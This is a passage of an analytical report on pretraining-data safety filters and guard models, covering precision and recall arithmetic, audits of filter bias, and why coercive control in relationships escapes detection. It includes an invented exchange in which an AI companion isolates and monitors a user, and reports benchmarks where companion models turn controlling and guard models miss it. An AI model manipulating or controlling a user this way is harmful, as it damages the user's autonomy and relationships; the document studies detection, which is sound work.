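Filtering sentence by sentence keeps the rest of the page, but the classifier judges each sentence without its context. Classifying whole documents doesn't always solve this, because a conversation may be split across several documents. For Dolma, Soldaini and colleagues stored each Reddit post and comment as a separate document, because models trained on text in this form did better on benchmarks than models trained on full threads. A pattern of controlling behavior that develops over twenty replies is then spread across twenty documents.

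Long pages are a problem because transformers can process only a limited amount of text at once. XLM-RoBERTa takes at most 512 tokens, which is less than 400 words of English and half of HarmFormer's limit. If a developer truncates longer pages, the filter scores only the opening of each one, so a thread that starts with greetings and turns to advice on controlling a partner after 600 words could get a low score. Hernández-Cano and colleagues don't mention in their description of the filter how they handled long pages.

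The alternative is to cut the page into chunks, score each one, and combine the scores. Developers often take the maximum, as Mendu and colleagues did with Perspective. This works well when the harm is concentrated in one place. Suppose a filter cuts two pages into ten chunks each and removes a page if any chunk scores above 0.5. In a news report, nine chunks score 0.05 and one, which quotes a slur, scores 0.9. In a thread of controlling messages, all ten chunks score 0.3. The filter removes the news report and keeps the thread. Averaging would score the thread higher than the report, at 0.3 against 0.135, but one violent passage in a long book would barely raise the book's score. And if every controlling message looks harmless alone and scores 0.05, neither method will find the thread.

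Taking the maximum also makes false alarms more likely on long pages. Elazar and colleagues (2023), in *What's In My Big Data?*, measured toxicity in several corpora, counting a document as toxic if a classifier flagged any one of its sentences. They found 5.75% of C4's documents toxic by this measure, against 0.01% with a word list. They suggest that the classifier may have detected subtleties that C4's blocklist missed. That may be partly right, but if a classifier wrongly flags one harmless sentence in a thousand, and its errors are independent, it will flag a harmless page of n sentences with probability

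1 − 0.999ⁿ

For 50 sentences this is 4.9%, and for 500 it is 39%, so a tiny error rate per sentence could account for much of the 5.75%.

The smallest unit a filter removes is the token, a word or part of a word. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed single tokens rather than whole documents, and their models lost less knowledge of neighbouring subjects as a result. The researchers filtered out medical text as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. To get labels, they identified 600 features of a 9-billion-parameter model's internal activity that responded to medical content. They labelled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of these features, then extended the label to neighbouring tokens that activated at least one. Labelling a whole corpus this way would have taken too much computation, so they trained a 224-million-parameter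 classifier to imitate the labels. It reads the text in both directions, because whether "virus" is a medical term depends on the words on either side.

The tokens that make a message controlling are much harder to identify. Rathi and Radford also tried giving every token the label of its sentence or document, and the resulting classifiers were only slightly worse. A developer could therefore label whole passages as controlling, though experiments on medical text can't show how well that would work.

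### From error rates to precision

To see what a filter will do to a corpus, we need its recall r, its false-positive rate f (the share of harmless pages that it flags), and the prevalence p, the share of pages that are harmful. Out of N pages, pN are harmful and the filter flags rpN of them. The other (1 − p)N are harmless and it flags f(1 − p)N of those. Precision is the harmful share of everything flagged, and N cancels out:

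precision = rp / (rp + f(1 − p))

If 3% of 1,000,000 pages are harmful, a filter with a recall of 0.8 and a false-positive rate of 0.02 flags 24,000 of the 30,000 harmful pages and 19,400 of the 970,000 harmless ones. Its precision is 55%, and 6,000 harmful pages stay in the corpus. To reach 90% precision at the same recall, the false-positive rate would have to fall below 0.3%.

Precision is lower for rarer harms. If only 0.3% of the pages were harmful, the same filter would flag 2,400 harmful pages and 19,940 harmless ones, for a precision of 11%. Coercive control is probably rarer on the web than harmful text as a whole, so a filter for it would need a very low false-positive rate, or most of the pages it removed would be harmless.

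Changing the threshold changes both r and f. The middle row below repeats the example with 3% prevalence, and the other two rows show invented results for the same classifier at a higher and a lower threshold.

| Threshold | Recall | False-positive rate | Harmful pages removed | Harmless pages removed | Precision | Harmful pages kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 0.60 | 0.005 | 18,000 | 4,850 | 79% | 12,000 |
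| Middle | 0.80 | 0.02 | 24,000 | 19,400 | 55% | 6,000 |
| Low | 0.95 | 0.10 | 28,500 | 97,000 | 23% | 1,500 |

The best threshold depends on how bad each kind of error is. Suppose a developer thinks keeping a harmful page is ten times as bad as losing a harmless one. Removing a group of pages is then worthwhile if more than one in eleven of them, about 9%, are harmful. Lowering the threshold from high to middle removes another 20,550 pages, of which 29% are harmful, so it is worthwhile. Lowering it from middle to low removes another 82,100, of which only 5% are harmful, so the developer should stop at the middle threshold.

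Rathi and Radford instead used the threshold with the highest F1 for most of their experiments. In the table, that would be the high threshold, with an F1 of 0.68 against 0.65 for the middle one. F1 implies a particular trade-off between the two errors, which may not be the one the developer wants. Rathi and Radford recognise this and also tested lower thresholds, which raise recall but reduce precision.

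The amount of text a developer needs can also determine the cut-off. Soldaini and colleagues compared two thresholds for the Dolma corpus. The filters removed 5.5% to 7.3% of the text at a threshold of 0.4, and 29.1% to 34.9% at 0.0004. Small test models generally did better on benchmarks after the heavier filtering. The researchers still chose 0.4, because Dolma's other filters removed mostly different text and the combined losses would have left the corpus too small. They planned to start with more web data in later versions and filter more strictly.

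Those two thresholds are so far apart because most of the classifiers' scores are close to 0 or 1. The team expected any threshold between 0.1 and 0.9 to give similar results. A calm but controlling message probably gets a score near 0, like most harmless sentences, so a developer might have to discard about a third of the text to remove it.

### Removing a fixed share

The Apertus rule of removing the top-scoring 5% of documents in each language depends only on the order of the scores. Training on a set that is half toxic tends to inflate scores on ordinary web pages, where toxicity is much rarer, but the rule still removes the same documents if their order doesn't change. A single score threshold could remove 1% of the documents in one language and 15% in another, because the nine networks' scores may not be comparable. With a fixed percentage, the team also knows in advance how much text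 it will lose.

But the rule removes 5% no matter how much harmful text there is. The table shows what would happen to a million pages if every harmful page ranked above every harmless one.

| Prevalence | Harmful pages removed | Harmless pages removed | Harmful pages kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 40,000 | 0 |
| 3% | 30,000 | 20,000 | 0 |
| 5% | 50,000 | 0 | 0 |
| 8% | 50,000 | 0 | 30,000 |

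If a filter removes the top-scoring 5% of pages, even a perfect classifier avoids both kinds of error only when exactly 5% of the pages are harmful. Mendu and colleagues' machine labels marked 3.9% of pages as toxic in FineWeb, the source of the English text that Apertus's filter covered. By that definition of harm, a perfect ranking would remove 11,000 harmless pages per million. A real ranking would make more errors. For example, if 3% of pages were harmful and the top 5% contained four-fifths of them, the filter would remove 26,000 harmless pages per million and keep 6,000 harmful ones.

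Prevalence probably also differs between Polish and Chinese. A developer could estimate it for each language by having people label a random sample. If prevalence were around 3%, about 1,100 pages would be enough to estimate it to within one percentage point with 95% confidence. All nine languages would need roughly 10,000 labels, about half the number of documents that Almeida and colleagues set aside just to test their toxicity classifier.

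## What filters remove and what they let through

The easiest way to check a filter is to read some of the text it flagged, which gives an estimate of its precision. Recall is harder to estimate because someone has to search a much larger set of pages, nearly all of them harmless, for harmful text the filter missed.

### Estimating recall from the text a filter kept

Suppose a filter flags 40,000 of a million pages and keeps the other 960,000. Annotators judge 60% of a random sample of the flagged pages to be harmful, so about 24,000 of the flagged pages are harmful. They then read 1,000 random kept pages and find that 10 of them, or 1%, are harmful, which implies about 9,600 harmful pages among all those kept.

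recall = 24,000 / (24,000 + 9,600) ≈ 71%

Ten is a small count, and another sample of 1,000 pages might easily have contained six harmful ones, or sixteen. Wilson's formula gives a 95% range of 0.54% to 1.83% for the harmful share of the kept pile, or roughly 5,200 to 17,600 pages, so recall could be anywhere from 58% to 82%. If annotators read 10,000 kept pages and found 100 harmful ones, the recall range would narrow to 67% to 75%. The sample of flagged pages adds some uncertainty, but if it contained 1,000 pages, it would move the ends of the 58% to 82% range by only about a percentage point.

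Lawyers have the same problem when they search large collections of documents for evidence. They use a measure called elusion, which *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (2021) defines as the number of relevant documents missed divided by the number of unread documents. The filter in the example has an elusion of only 1%, even though it missed 29% of the harmful pages. *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (2012) describes the same method of sampling both piles and notes that the estimate is slightly biased because recall is a ratio. In the example, the estimate would be too high by about half a percentage point on average, which matters little compared with the range of 24 points.

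Reading more flagged pages would not help much. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026), in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation*, prove that labels from the flagged pages alone can't put any useful limit on how much a filter missed. For example, two corpora could have the same flagged pages with the same labels, but the filter's recall would be 100% if every kept page were harmless and 2.4% if every kept page were harmful. No calculation based only on the flagged pages' labels can distinguish these two cases.

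They also prove that, to rule out m or more missed pages among N kept pages, an auditor must label a number of pages that grows in proportion to N/m, even if the auditor uses earlier labels to choose the next page. A developer who wanted 95% confidence that fewer than 1,000 harmful pages remained among the 960,000 kept would have to read about 2,900 of them and find none harmful.

These guarantees assume that every label is correct, which is unlikely because people disagree about what counts as harmful. If annotators mistakenly label 0.5% of harmless pages as harmful, about five of the ten harmful pages in the kept sample are errors. The filter then missed about 4,800 pages instead of 9,600, and its recall is 83%. The guarantees also require new labels, because once a developer has used labels to improve a filter, the filter will probably do better on those pages than on others.

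Labelling thousands of mostly harmless pages is expensive. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023) looked for a cheaper method in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*. They studied social media moderation rather than training data, but the statistics are the same. Their method uses a classifier's scores to divide posts into groups, and annotators label more posts from the groups where harm is more likely. In their simulations, this made estimates of recall more efficient.

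The method saves the most labels when the harmful pages a filter misses have middling scores, so it helps less with calm, controlling messages, which probably score near zero. If annotators read 500 of 900,000 kept pages with very low scores and find no harm, up to about 5,400 of the 900,000 could still be harmful, at 95% confidence.

No sampling method can correct for a harm that is missing from the annotators' guidelines. Suppose a filter keeps 5,000 threads on how to isolate a partner, and the guidelines cover only hate, violence and sexual content. The filter's published recall would be 71%, but counting the threads as harmful would lower it to 62%.

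### Two checks against labelled text

Some developers check only what their filter flagged. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) scored documents from Dolma 3, the corpus behind Olmo 3, with SafeLM, a classifier that Maini and colleagues had built to find unsafe text in pretraining corpora. SafeLM rates documents from 0 (safe) to 5 (severe). Minder and colleagues treated a rating of 3 or more as harmful, which applied to 4.7% of documents. They then had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 rate some of these documents again. Of 975 documents that SafeLM had rated severe, Claude confirmed that rating for only 2.7% and rated 61% benign. Typical false positives were domain registration records, source code, spam and chemical safety data sheets.

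The 2.7% makes SafeLM look worse than it is, because a document that Claude downgraded from 5 to 3 still counts as harmful. But documents that SafeLM rated 3 make up more than half of everything it flagged, and Claude rated 85% of them lower, which put them below the cut-off. Even if every document rated 4 was correctly flagged, SafeLM's precision would be at most about 38%. Minder and colleagues could tolerate this low precision because their main method adds a comment to flagged documents and deletes nothing. If they had used SafeLM as an ordinary filter, at least six in ten deletions would have been mistakes according to Claude's ratings.

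The audit does not estimate recall, as the team acknowledges, because both samples came from the flagged documents. Sampling another thousand documents from below the cut-off would have given a rough estimate. Maini and colleagues had tried to raise recall when they scored their own data by taking the higher of two classifiers' scores. This catches harmful text that only one classifier gives a high score, but a false positive from either one also flags a harmless page.

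*SLAyiNG* (Veloso, Hirlimann and colleagues, 2025) measured both precision and recall, but only on sentences containing queer slang. The sentences came from Reddit, podcasts and film subtitles, and were labelled by hand. The test set has 395 harmful sentences, such as insults and negative stereotypes, and 395 harmless ones. One of the four classifiers tested is the fastText hate speech filter from Dolma. The last column is calculated from the other two.

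| Classifier | Precision | Recall | Harmless sentences flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma's fastText filter | 0.82 | 0.29 | 6% |
| Detoxify | 0.80 | 0.55 | 13% |
| RoBERTa trained on ToxiGen | 0.82 | 0.55 | 12% |
| HateBERT trained on ToxiGen | 0.72 | 0.80 | 31% |

Dolma's filter missed 71% of the harmful sentences. The ToxiGen models, trained to recognise hate without slurs, found more. The version based on HateBERT found 80% but also flagged nearly a third of the harmless sentences. All four precision figures are high mainly because half the test set is harmful. If only 3% of the sentences were harmful, precision would be about 13% for Dolma's filter and about 7% for the HateBERT version. Queer slang is difficult for these classifiers because speakers often use former slurs as friendly terms, so the figures probably understate how well the classifiers do on ordinary web text.

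### Seven filters on the same text

Researchers can also compare filters with one another, which requires no labels. Stranisci and Hardmeier ran seven filters over five samples of Common Crawl, each with about 103,000 English documents. They tested only text that named a person with an entry in Wikidata, a public database, so that they could look up the person's gender and origin. Two of the filters are word lists, the one used to filter C4 and a list of slurs based on the Hatebase lexicon. Three are toxicity classifiers: Perspective API, Dolma's fastText filter, and profanity-check, which the developers of the Pile corpus had used. The researchers trained the other two, which are quality classifiers modeled on GPT-3's.

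The two word lists match text on different subjects. The C4 list's most frequent matches include "sex", "porn" and "nude", while the Hatebase list's include "slave" and "married to", which must both appear in many harmless histories and biographies.

The toxicity classifiers differ too, even though they are supposed to detect much the same thing. Perspective flagged 459 sentences, profanity-check 2,155 and fastText 2,649. Profanity-check also flagged 90% of the sentences that Perspective flagged, but only 35.8% (about 950) of those that fastText flagged. Profanity-check and fastText together flagged roughly 3,850 sentences, but only a quarter of these were flagged by both, so a developer who replaced one with the other would remove mostly different text. Some of the difference may come from thresholds, since the researchers required a score of 0.8 from Perspective and profanity-check but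 used fastText's own classification. The comparison also can't show which classifier is right, because nobody labelled the sentences.

The quality classifiers removed far more. The one trained to recognise text like Wikipedia's removed 15% of sentences, and the one trained on OpenWebText, a collection of pages that Reddit users had recommended, removed 45%. To see whether these classifiers removed toxic text, Stranisci and Hardmeier looked at the sentences that the word lists or toxicity classifiers had flagged. The OpenWebText classifier kept 69.3% of them. For the Wikipedia classifier, the version of the paper published at the AAAI conference gives 93.5% in the text and 90.5% in a table, and doesn't explain the difference.

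The Wikipedia classifier kept 85% of all sentences and, by either figure, a larger share of the toxic ones. The OpenWebText classifier kept 55% of all sentences, so filtering with it would raise the toxic share of the remaining text by about a quarter. A classifier trained on ratings of educational value might do better than these simple ones, but developers can't assume that it does. The Apertus team could have tested its decision to exempt text selected this way from toxicity filtering by checking a few thousand pages.

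### Guard models as a second opinion

Guard models cover more kinds of harm than most filters, so the text they flag can suggest what the filters miss. In a 2026 audit, Stranisci and colleagues compared the guard models Llama Guard 3, MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard with four training-data filters: the C4 list, the Hatebase list, Dolma's fastText filter and a version of HateBERT trained on posts from banned Reddit communities. HateBERT flagged less than 1% of the sentences about any group in the audit, so the comparison was effectively with the other three filters.

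Agreement among the guard models was uneven. MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard had a Cohen's kappa of 0.60 with each other, but Llama Guard 3 reached only 0.34 with MD-Judge and 0.30 with Qwen3Guard. The C4 list, which contains mostly sexual words, had a kappa of 0.50 with both MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard, so it matched their verdicts more closely than Llama Guard 3 did. The Hatebase list, Dolma's filter and HateBERT agreed only weakly with all three guard models.

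The choice of sentences may explain part of this result. The team combined every sentence that at least one filter had flagged with other sentences from the same documents. The C4 list accounted for about half of the flagged sentences, so sexual text must be much more common in this material than in a random crawl. A word list and a guard model are also most likely to agree on sexual text. The kappas could be quite different on a random sample of the web.

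The guards also flagged sentences that all four filters had passed. Privacy and intellectual property cases dominate Llama Guard 3's verdicts, but many other flagged sentences contained content that no filter in the audit looks for. Of Qwen3Guard's verdicts on the passed sentences, 24.0% concerned non-violent illegal acts, 22.8% politically sensitive topics, 19.7% sexual content and 17.1% unethical acts. The last category could include coercive control, but Stranisci and colleagues don't report how many of these sentences involve it, if any.

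The filters are designed to detect toxicity, yet MD-Judge classified 2,948 of the sentences they passed, or 1.1%, under representation and toxicity. This is not a reliable estimate of how much of the text the filters pass in a whole corpus is toxic. The labels came from a single guard model, and nobody checked all 2,948. The passed sentences also came from documents in which a filter had flagged something else, and such documents probably contain more harmful text than average.

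Two students annotated 500 of the audit's sentences. They would have kept 88.5% of the sentences that filters had flagged and 91.3% of those that guard models had flagged. Their most common reason, given for 76 sentences, was that the sentence contained practical information. One of these, flagged by Dolma's filter, describes how someone examines a wart by scraping off a little skin. The students also wanted to keep 54 sentences as political viewpoints and 16 as first-person testimony, a category that could include survivors' accounts of abuse.

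The share of removals from a corpus that are mistakes is probably lower than nine in ten, because the sample favoured disagreements between filters and guards. It contained fewer sentences flagged by both than a random sample of flagged text would, and people would probably want to remove more of those. The students also weighed the harm of keeping a sentence against the harm of removing it, which could lead to opposite decisions about similar text. One escort advertisement was a candidate for removal because it objectified women, while another was worth keeping because some sex workers might otherwise feel unrepresented.

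The exact percentages are uncertain because there were only two annotators, with a kappa of 0.46. But people rejected almost nine in ten of the filter's flags, and a filter with high precision would produce that result only in a very unusual sample. The SafeLM audit supports the same conclusion, even though it used a different classifier, whole documents and a model as the judge.

### Whose text goes missing

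False positives do more damage to a corpus when they are concentrated on text by or about a particular group. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* gave an early and influential example in 2021. It compared C4 with a version that had gone through every filter except the word list. The list removed 30 million of 395 million documents, or 7.6%, but 21% of the text. On average, removed documents were more than three times as long as those kept, as expected when a single listed word is enough to remove a page.

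Dodge and colleagues sorted a sample of 100,000 removed documents into 50 clusters by vocabulary to see what they were about. Only 16 clusters, with 31% of the documents, were mainly sexual. Others concerned medicine, science, law or politics. Among the identity terms the researchers checked, words for sexual orientations such as "gay" and "lesbian" were the most strongly associated with removal. The researchers also read 50 of the removed documents that used these two words. Of these, 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual, and several of these inoffensive documents discussed same-sex marriage or relationships. The rest, a majority of this small sample, were at least arguably what the list was meant to remove.

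The list also removed 42% of documents in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those in White-aligned English. A model trained on tweets assigned the dialect labels, and it may not classify long web pages reliably. Even if the labels are right, the word list explains only part of why African American English is so rare in C4. The dialect made up 0.07% of documents after the list was applied and, by a rough calculation from the removal rate, 0.11% before. Nearly all of the shortage must therefore come from the crawl, the earlier filters or the way the model assigns dialects.

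C4 dates from 2019, and its removal rates don't apply to filters that use the same list less strictly, such as ELMOD's. Stranisci and Hardmeier's results are more recent and cover several methods. The table shows the percentage of mentions of named people that each filter removed. "Post-colonial" is their term for people from formerly colonised countries and for certain minorities in Western countries, such as African Americans.

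| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 word list | 2.3 | 1.6 | 4.2 | 3.0 |
| Hatebase word list | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Perspective API | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| profanity-check | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.89 | 0.52 |
| Dolma's fastText filter | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Wikipedia quality classifier | 15.1 | 17.2 | 12.7 | 11.2 |
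| OpenWebText quality classifier | 44.6 | 42.6 | 33.1 | 33.4 |

Dolma's filter removed mentions of Western women at three times the rate for Western men, and the C4 list at nearly twice the rate. Stranisci and Hardmeier's conclusion that women always lose the most under word lists and toxicity classifiers is slightly too strong, because Perspective treated all four groups almost alike and the Hatebase list removed more mentions of post-colonial men than of Western women. Part of the gap between Western women and men comes from pornography. The occupation that filters removed most often for Western women was pornographic actor, which isn't among their five most common occupations in the unfiltered text. The developers intended some of these removals, but nobody can tell how many without labels.

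Across the whole corpus, filtering with the C4 list lowers women's share of mentions only slightly, from 21.5% to 21.2%. The OpenWebText quality classifier has a much larger effect in the opposite direction, raising women's share to 24.7%. A developer worried about how a corpus represents men and women should therefore look at the quality filter first. But the test counts only people with a Wikidata entry, so it doesn't measure what happens to text about private individuals, including most victims of abuse.

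The 2026 audit also covers sentences that use words such as "transgender" or "woman" without naming anyone. The percentages below are the share of these sentences that each system flagged.

| System | Role | Cisgender | Transgender | Man | Woman |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 word list | Filter | 48.5 | 76.8 | 47.3 | 61.4 |
| Hatebase word list | Filter | 5.7 | 3.5 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Dolma's fastText filter | Filter | 23.0 | 20.5 | 23.5 | 25.5 |
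| HateBERT | Filter | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Llama Guard 3 | Guard model | 21.5 | 38.1 | 19.4 | 30.1 |
| MD-Judge | Guard model | 33.0 | 48.1 | 31.3 | 43.3 |
| Qwen3Guard | Guard model | 43.6 | 68.3 | 42.1 | 56.5 |

All three guard models flagged mentions of transgender people much more often than mentions of cisgender people. Among the training-data filters, only the C4 list did the same. The Hatebase list and Dolma's filter flagged mentions of transgender people slightly less often than mentions of cisgender people, which doesn't support Stranisci and colleagues' conclusion that all the filters flag marginalised groups too often.

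Every percentage in this table is also much higher than it would be on ordinary text, because the team calculated the rates only on sentences that at least one filter had already flagged. This can create a difference between groups where none exists. Suppose a corpus has 10,000 sentences about each of two groups, and a word list flags 100 sentences about each, or 1%. Other filters flag another 100 sentences about group A but only 30 about group B. The word list has then flagged 100 of the 200 flagged sentences about group A, or 50%, and 100 of the 130 about group B, or 77%. It now seems to flag group B more often, and the gap is about as large as the one between cisgender and transgender mentions in the audit.

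The C4 list may well remove mentions of transgender people more often in ordinary text, given what Dodge and colleagues found for words about sexual orientation, but the audit can't show this. The guard models' rates have a similar problem. If the flagged sentences about transgender people are more often pornographic than the others, even a guard model that judged every sentence correctly would flag more of them. Stranisci and Hardmeier's test provides better evidence about women, because they measured removals as a share of all mentions.

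The audit's most extreme rates are for Central America. The C4 list flagged 99.3% of mentions, Qwen3Guard 98.7% and Llama Guard 3 95.9%, while Dolma's filter flagged only 8.1%. Rates this close to 100% could mean many of the sentences come from a few similar pages, such as a network of pornographic sites. If so, the team's ranges for these rates are too narrow, because they treat each sentence as independent. Counting each website once would be a simple check.

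Safety filters may not be the main reason a group's language is missing from a corpus. Veloso and colleagues examined how well a model trained on Dolma could predict sentences with different queer slang terms. The toxicity scores from Dolma's filters had no significant relationship with the model's performance, but the quality scores did, with the model doing worse on terms whose sentences scored low. Veloso and colleagues therefore suggest that quality filters may be removing queer slang. However, rare and informal words might both lower a sentence's quality score and make it hard to predict, even if the filter removed nothing. Training two models on the same corpus, one with the quality filter applied and one without, would distinguish between the two explanations.

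## Why coercive and controlling language can pass

Filters can miss coercive control because someone can restrict a partner's life with messages that sound caring. They often make the opposite error with queer slang, wrongly flagging it because some of its friendly words look like insults.

Evan Stark developed the concept of coercive control, which he treats as a crime against liberty that need not involve violence. His *Coercive Control* gives examples such as food logs and rules about how a woman dresses, speaks and works. *Controlling or coercive behaviour*, a definition from HMICFRS, the inspectorate of police forces in England and Wales, names four means of control: isolation, intimidation, degradation and "micro-regulation of everyday life". It also stresses that the behaviour continues over time. The Serious Crime Act 2015 makes controlling or coercive behaviour towards a partner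 or relative a criminal offence.

A toxicity filter may detect intimidation and degradation, since intimidation often involves threats, degradation often involves insults, and Jigsaw's labels include both. But isolation and micro-regulation can consist entirely of everyday sentences, such as "text me when you get there". Whether such a sentence is coercive depends on information that a single message rarely contains: how often one partner makes the demand, what happens if the other doesn't comply, and whether the other is free to say no.

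### A constructed example

This exchange is invented, and no classifier has scored it. A woman tells her AI companion, a chatbot playing a devoted boyfriend, that she is having dinner with her sister. "That sounds lovely, sweetheart," he replies. "Text me when you get there, and every half hour after that, so I know you're safe." She says that every half hour seems like a lot. "I only worry because I love you," he says. "And your sister always leaves you so upset. I'm not sure she wants you to be happy." She offers to stay at home. "No, you can go tonight," he says. "Be back by ten, and next time ask me before you say yes to her."

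The half-hourly messages let him monitor her evening, and the remark about the sister encourages her to distrust a relative. He gives her permission as if he had the right to refuse it. The exchange has elements of isolation and micro-regulation, but no insult or explicit threat.

A word list would probably match nothing, because the exchange contains no slur, obscenity or sexual term. A toxicity classifier that scores each sentence separately, as Dolma's training-data filter does, would have little more evidence to use. The remark about the sister is the harshest sentence, and people say similar things about relatives without trying to control anyone. A fastText model would hardly do better by scoring the whole exchange at once, because nearly all the words are ordinary.

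A large guard model might detect that the boyfriend is making the woman's decisions, but it would still have to match this to a category in its taxonomy. Llama Guard 3 has no category for controlling behaviour, so "safe" could be the correct answer under its policy. The only Qwen3Guard category that could apply is its catch-all for unethical acts.

People might also hesitate over this exchange, because half-hourly messages could be sensible if the woman had recently been ill or someone was stalking her. *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (Juneja and Lomidze, 2026) dealt with a similar problem when testing Replika, a popular companion app, with simulated users. The researchers judged each reply against the user's previous message and situation, because validation that supports one person can harm another who is at high risk. A language model's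 labels for the replies matched human labels 84% of the time, which is encouraging, but the model had context that a sentence-level filter lacks.

### Perspective's scores for quiet coercion

The closest thing to a direct test of a training-data filter is a study of Perspective API. In *Critical Perspectives*, Piedras, Rosenblatt and Wilkins (2023) wrote 250 examples of one or two sentences in ten categories, including blackmail and gaslighting (making people doubt their own perceptions).

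One blackmail example offers to keep a secret "as long as you do what I tell you". Perspective gave it a toxicity score of 11.6%, compared with 67.2% for "It's so freaking crazy that he surfed a 40-foot wave". On average, Perspective scored the blackmail examples at 15.7% and the gaslighting examples at 15.5%, while the researchers rated them at 68.2% and 56.5%.

These averages exaggerate how often Perspective would miss such language. For 15 of the 25 examples in each category, the researchers wrote candidates and kept only those that Perspective scored below 50%. They wrote the other ten without checking the scores, but used what they had learned from the first 15. They also supplied the human ratings themselves. The test shows that coercive sentences can get very low scores, but it doesn't measure how often they do.

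For some examples, a low score may even be right. One of the gaslighting sentences, "You shouldn't think that way", scored 11.3%. Most people who write this are disagreeing with someone, so a filter that removed it would remove a lot of ordinary argument. A better classifier of single sentences wouldn't solve this, because the sentence alone doesn't show whether it is gaslighting.

*Identifying Different Layers of Online Misogyny* (2022) used Perspective to score tweets that were not written to fool it. Tweets with explicit misogyny resembled the comments that Perspective was trained to score as toxic. Scores for implicit misogyny were spread almost evenly, with more very low scores than very high ones, so a filter based on Perspective would keep many of these tweets at any usual threshold. Misogyny in public posts is a different harm from control within a relationship, but both can be expressed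 in polite language.

### A taxonomy that includes control

In *The Dark Side of AI Companionship*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) created a harm taxonomy that three later benchmarks for AI companions use in full or in part. They collected 35,390 excerpts of conversations with Replika that users had posted on Reddit between 2017 and 2023. They first tried to label the excerpts with categories from existing lists of AI harms. After coding 400 excerpts, they found that these lists lacked categories for manipulation, sexual harassment and infidelity, so they added categories from research on human relationships.

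The taxonomy has 13 harmful behaviours in six groups. One group, relational transgression, covers disregard, control, manipulation and infidelity. It accounts for 25.9% of the harmful instances, with 6.2% for control and 3.5% for manipulation. These percentages describe what users chose to post, which may be quite different from what usually happens in private chats.

Zhang and colleagues label overt coercion "control" and subtle coercion "manipulation". In one example of control, a user asks Replika whether to leave work early, and it says yes, "because you want to spend more time with me". In the constructed exchange, the curfew and the permission are control, while the remark about the sister is closer to manipulation. Two labellers could easily agree that the exchange is harmful but choose different categories.

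Control in this taxonomy is also narrower than Stark's concept of coercive control. Each excerpt is a screenshot of a few messages, so its label can mark a controlling remark but can't show whether the behaviour continued. A classifier trained on these labels could learn to recognise commands and still miss control exerted through a series of requests.

### Guard models and simulated companions

*CompanionSafe* (Liao, Li and colleagues, 2026), published in October, adopted the same 13 categories for a much larger test of AI companions. The test uses 1,300 generated settings, 100 for each category. Each setting has a simulated user with a background and worries, a matching companion character, and a situation designed to provoke one particular harm.

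Gemini 3.8 Flash played the user, with instructions to press for the harmful behaviour. Ten models, including Gemini 3.8 Flash, took turns playing the companion without being told what the test was about. The team generated separate dialogues with one, three, five and seven companion replies. Claude Sonnet 5 then judged whether each dialogue was unsafe and identified the replies that made it unsafe. The average share of unsafe dialogues rose from 9.80% with one reply to 28.14% with seven.

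Of the seven-reply dialogues that became unsafe, 83.58% did so after the first reply. This is not strong evidence that harm develops gradually, because six of the seven replies come after the first. If the first unsafe reply were equally likely to be any of the seven, the figure would be 86%. About 40% of these dialogues became unsafe at the second or third reply, and only 15.92% at the sixth or seventh.

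The simulated user may also have affected the timing. About 4.6% of all seven-reply dialogues were unsafe at the first reply, less than half the rate in one-reply dialogues. The companion models didn't know how long a dialogue would last, so the simulated user probably applied pressure more slowly when it had more turns.

The late failures still matter for any classifier that reads only the start of a text, such as a training-data filter that cuts off long pages. But the judge could point to the reply where the harm began, so these failures don't show that the harm was invisible in individual replies. Coercive control that develops over months of ordinary messages would be harder to find.

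To test guard models, Liao and colleagues took two excerpts from each unsafe dialogue. One ends with the first offending reply and counts as unsafe, and the other stops just before that reply and counts as safe. They used 16,846 excerpts to train CompanionGuard, a version of Llama Guard 3, and kept 857 for testing.

The table shows results on those 857 excerpts. Binary F1 measures how well a system separates safe from unsafe excerpts, regardless of which category it chooses. The shares flagged are calculated from the reported accuracy and F1. The three general models' scores on control are calculated from their reported averages. gpt-oss-safeguard is an OpenAI guard model that can follow a policy its operator supplies.

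| System | Policy used | Unsafe excerpts flagged | Safe excerpts flagged | Binary F1 | F1 on control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | Its own | 23% | 9% | 35.40% | n/a |
| Llama Guard 3 | 13 categories | 16% | 3% | 26.41% | 0% |
| Qwen3Guard | Its own | 47% | 33% | 56.14% | n/a |
| Qwen3Guard | 13 categories | 30% | 14% | 43.66% | 0% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | Its own | 36% | 22% | 48.16% | n/a |
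| gpt-oss-safeguard | 13 categories | 46% | 19% | 58.51% | 22.86% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 13 categories | 82% | 44% | 78.33% | 57% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 13 categories | 94% | 73% | 78.61% | 64% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 13 categories | 71% | 36% | 73.46% | 69% |
| CompanionGuard | 13 categories | 74% | 27% | 77.46% | 78.12% |

The two zeros mean only that Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard never correctly used the label "control", which isn't part of the taxonomy they were trained on. Either guard may have flagged some controlling replies under another label. Both also did worse at separating safe from unsafe excerpts when they had to use the new categories, so the unfamiliar policy itself seems to have caused some of their errors. The binary scores are a fairer measure of the guards, but they combine all 13 harms, so they don't show how many controlling replies each guard caught.

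Even with its own policy, Llama Guard 3 missed 77% of the unsafe excerpts. Qwen3Guard found more of them but also flagged a third of the safe ones. The safe excerpts are hard to classify because each comes from a conversation that is about to become harmful, so the guards would probably flag a smaller share of ordinary conversations.

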